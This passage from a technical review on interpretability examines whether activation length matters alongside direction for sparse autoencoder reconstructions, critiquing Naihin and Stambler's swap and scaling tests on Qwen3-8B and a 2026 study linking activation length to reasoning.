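
Each swap gives a token either the direction or the length of another token's activation. Swapping the direction replaces nearly everything the vector represents, while swapping the length may change the vector only slightly, since the activations of most ordinary tokens probably have fairly similar lengths. The figure of 219 therefore depends on how tokens' activations differ as well as on how sensitive the model is.

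The scaling test makes large changes to length and gives much smaller ratios. At layer 9, multiplying the length by a factor between 0.5 and 5 did almost half as much damage as using a random direction. So large enough changes in length do affect Qwen3-8B. None of these tests uses changes of 10% to 20%, the range most relevant to SAEs.

In both the swaps and the scaling test, length matters less in deeper layers. Naihin and Stambler attribute the scaling result to RMSNorm gradually erasing length, but each RMSNorm completely removes length from its own input, and the residual stream keeps it throughout. Their explanation for the swaps, that fewer layers remain in which length can influence direction, is more convincing.

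Their substitution scores also suggest that the standard SAE's puzzling overshoot was rare in the text used for this test. On SAEBench's scale, where 1 means that the predictions are unchanged, the standard SAE scored 0.985 for KL divergence, the same as both cosine-scored SAEs. If a quarter of its reconstructions had been 9.5 times too long, the additions of all later layers would have counted about a tenth as much on those tokens, which should have lowered the score.

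### Evidence that length carries information

Naihin and Stambler saw a reversal only on the sentiment task, and they suggest that length carries useful information there. The evidence for this is weak. The standard SAE beat only the cosine-scored SAE with a separate exponent per feature. The cosine-scored SAE with a shared exponent scored 92.4%, slightly above the standard SAE. All three scores come from a single training run.

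Naihin and Stambler tested this more directly by removing one SAE feature's direction at a time from the activations and measuring the change in predictions. They then checked whether the cosine between activation and feature or the dot product, which includes length, better predicted the size of that change across tokens. In Qwen3-8B, the cosine was the better predictor for about 44% of features at layer 9, 65% at layer 18 and 78% at layer 27. The trend was reversed in models with LayerNorm. In Pythia-2.8B, for example, the cosine was the better predictor for all features at layer 8 but for only 40% at layer 24.

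The residual-stream argument doesn't predict this decline, because it implies that length should matter less with depth in both families. Naihin and Stambler suggest that LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean preserves some information about length, but they have not tested this. Their explanation can't be true of length alone, because LayerNorm removes length. Longer activations might also point in different directions from shorter ones, in which case length would help predict an effect that direction causes. Another weakness of the test is that much of the cosine's advantage in Qwen3-8B came from differences between tokens with short and long activations. Among tokens with activations of similar length, the cosine did better only 40% to 70% of the time.

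*The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats activation length as a sign of how intensively a model is reasoning. In Qwen3 and Llama models, activations were longer when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. Across layers, length had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 with the strength of SAE features linked to reasoning. Some of this correlation would appear even if length had no link to reasoning, because longer activations need stronger features to reconstruct them, and both length and feature strength grow with depth.

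Their intervention is better evidence. In the last quarter of the layers, they shortened unusually long activations to 10% of their length, and compared the effect with shortening the activations of the same proportion of tokens chosen at random. Accuracy on reasoning benchmarks fell much further when they shortened the long ones. The model therefore needs those activations to be long, at least in the sense that cutting their length tenfold does harm. This doesn't show that their length represents reasoning, because long activations may occur on tokens that matter more, where any disturbance would reduce accuracy.

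Zhang and colleagues also used activation length to improve answers, with an average relative gain of 4.5% across three methods. One method picks the candidate answer with the largest total activation length, summed over all its tokens, so it favours answers with more tokens regardless of their activations. The researchers caution that length is not a complete description of reasoning. A researcher can also read a signal that the next sublayer cannot. Inside the model, the length of the residual stream vector determines how far each addition turns it, and a longer vector turns less.

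### What follows for different uses

Length has no effect when a program compares whole embeddings by cosine, as is usual with CLIP, but it does affect dot products unless the program normalises the reconstructions first. Suppose a search query and two images all have embeddings of length 1, and the images' cosines with the query are 0.60 and 0.55. If an SAE preserves both images' directions but makes the first embedding 15% too short and the second 5% too short, the dot products become 0.51 and 0.52, and the wrong image ranks first. Shortening every image embedding by the same factor would preserve the ranking, but it could still push scores below a fixed threshold. If only the query passes through the SAE, a change in its length scales all the scores equally and doesn't affect the ranking.

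When a reconstruction is put back into the middle of a network, length errors of around 10% appear to do little harm compared with the accompanying errors in direction. Larger length errors can do more harm, especially in early layers. The most informative way to check a given model is to repeat Gurnee's two controls, which substitute first the original activation rescaled to the reconstruction's length, then the reconstruction rescaled to the original length. Restoring the length does not always help. In GPT-2 it made the predictions slightly worse.
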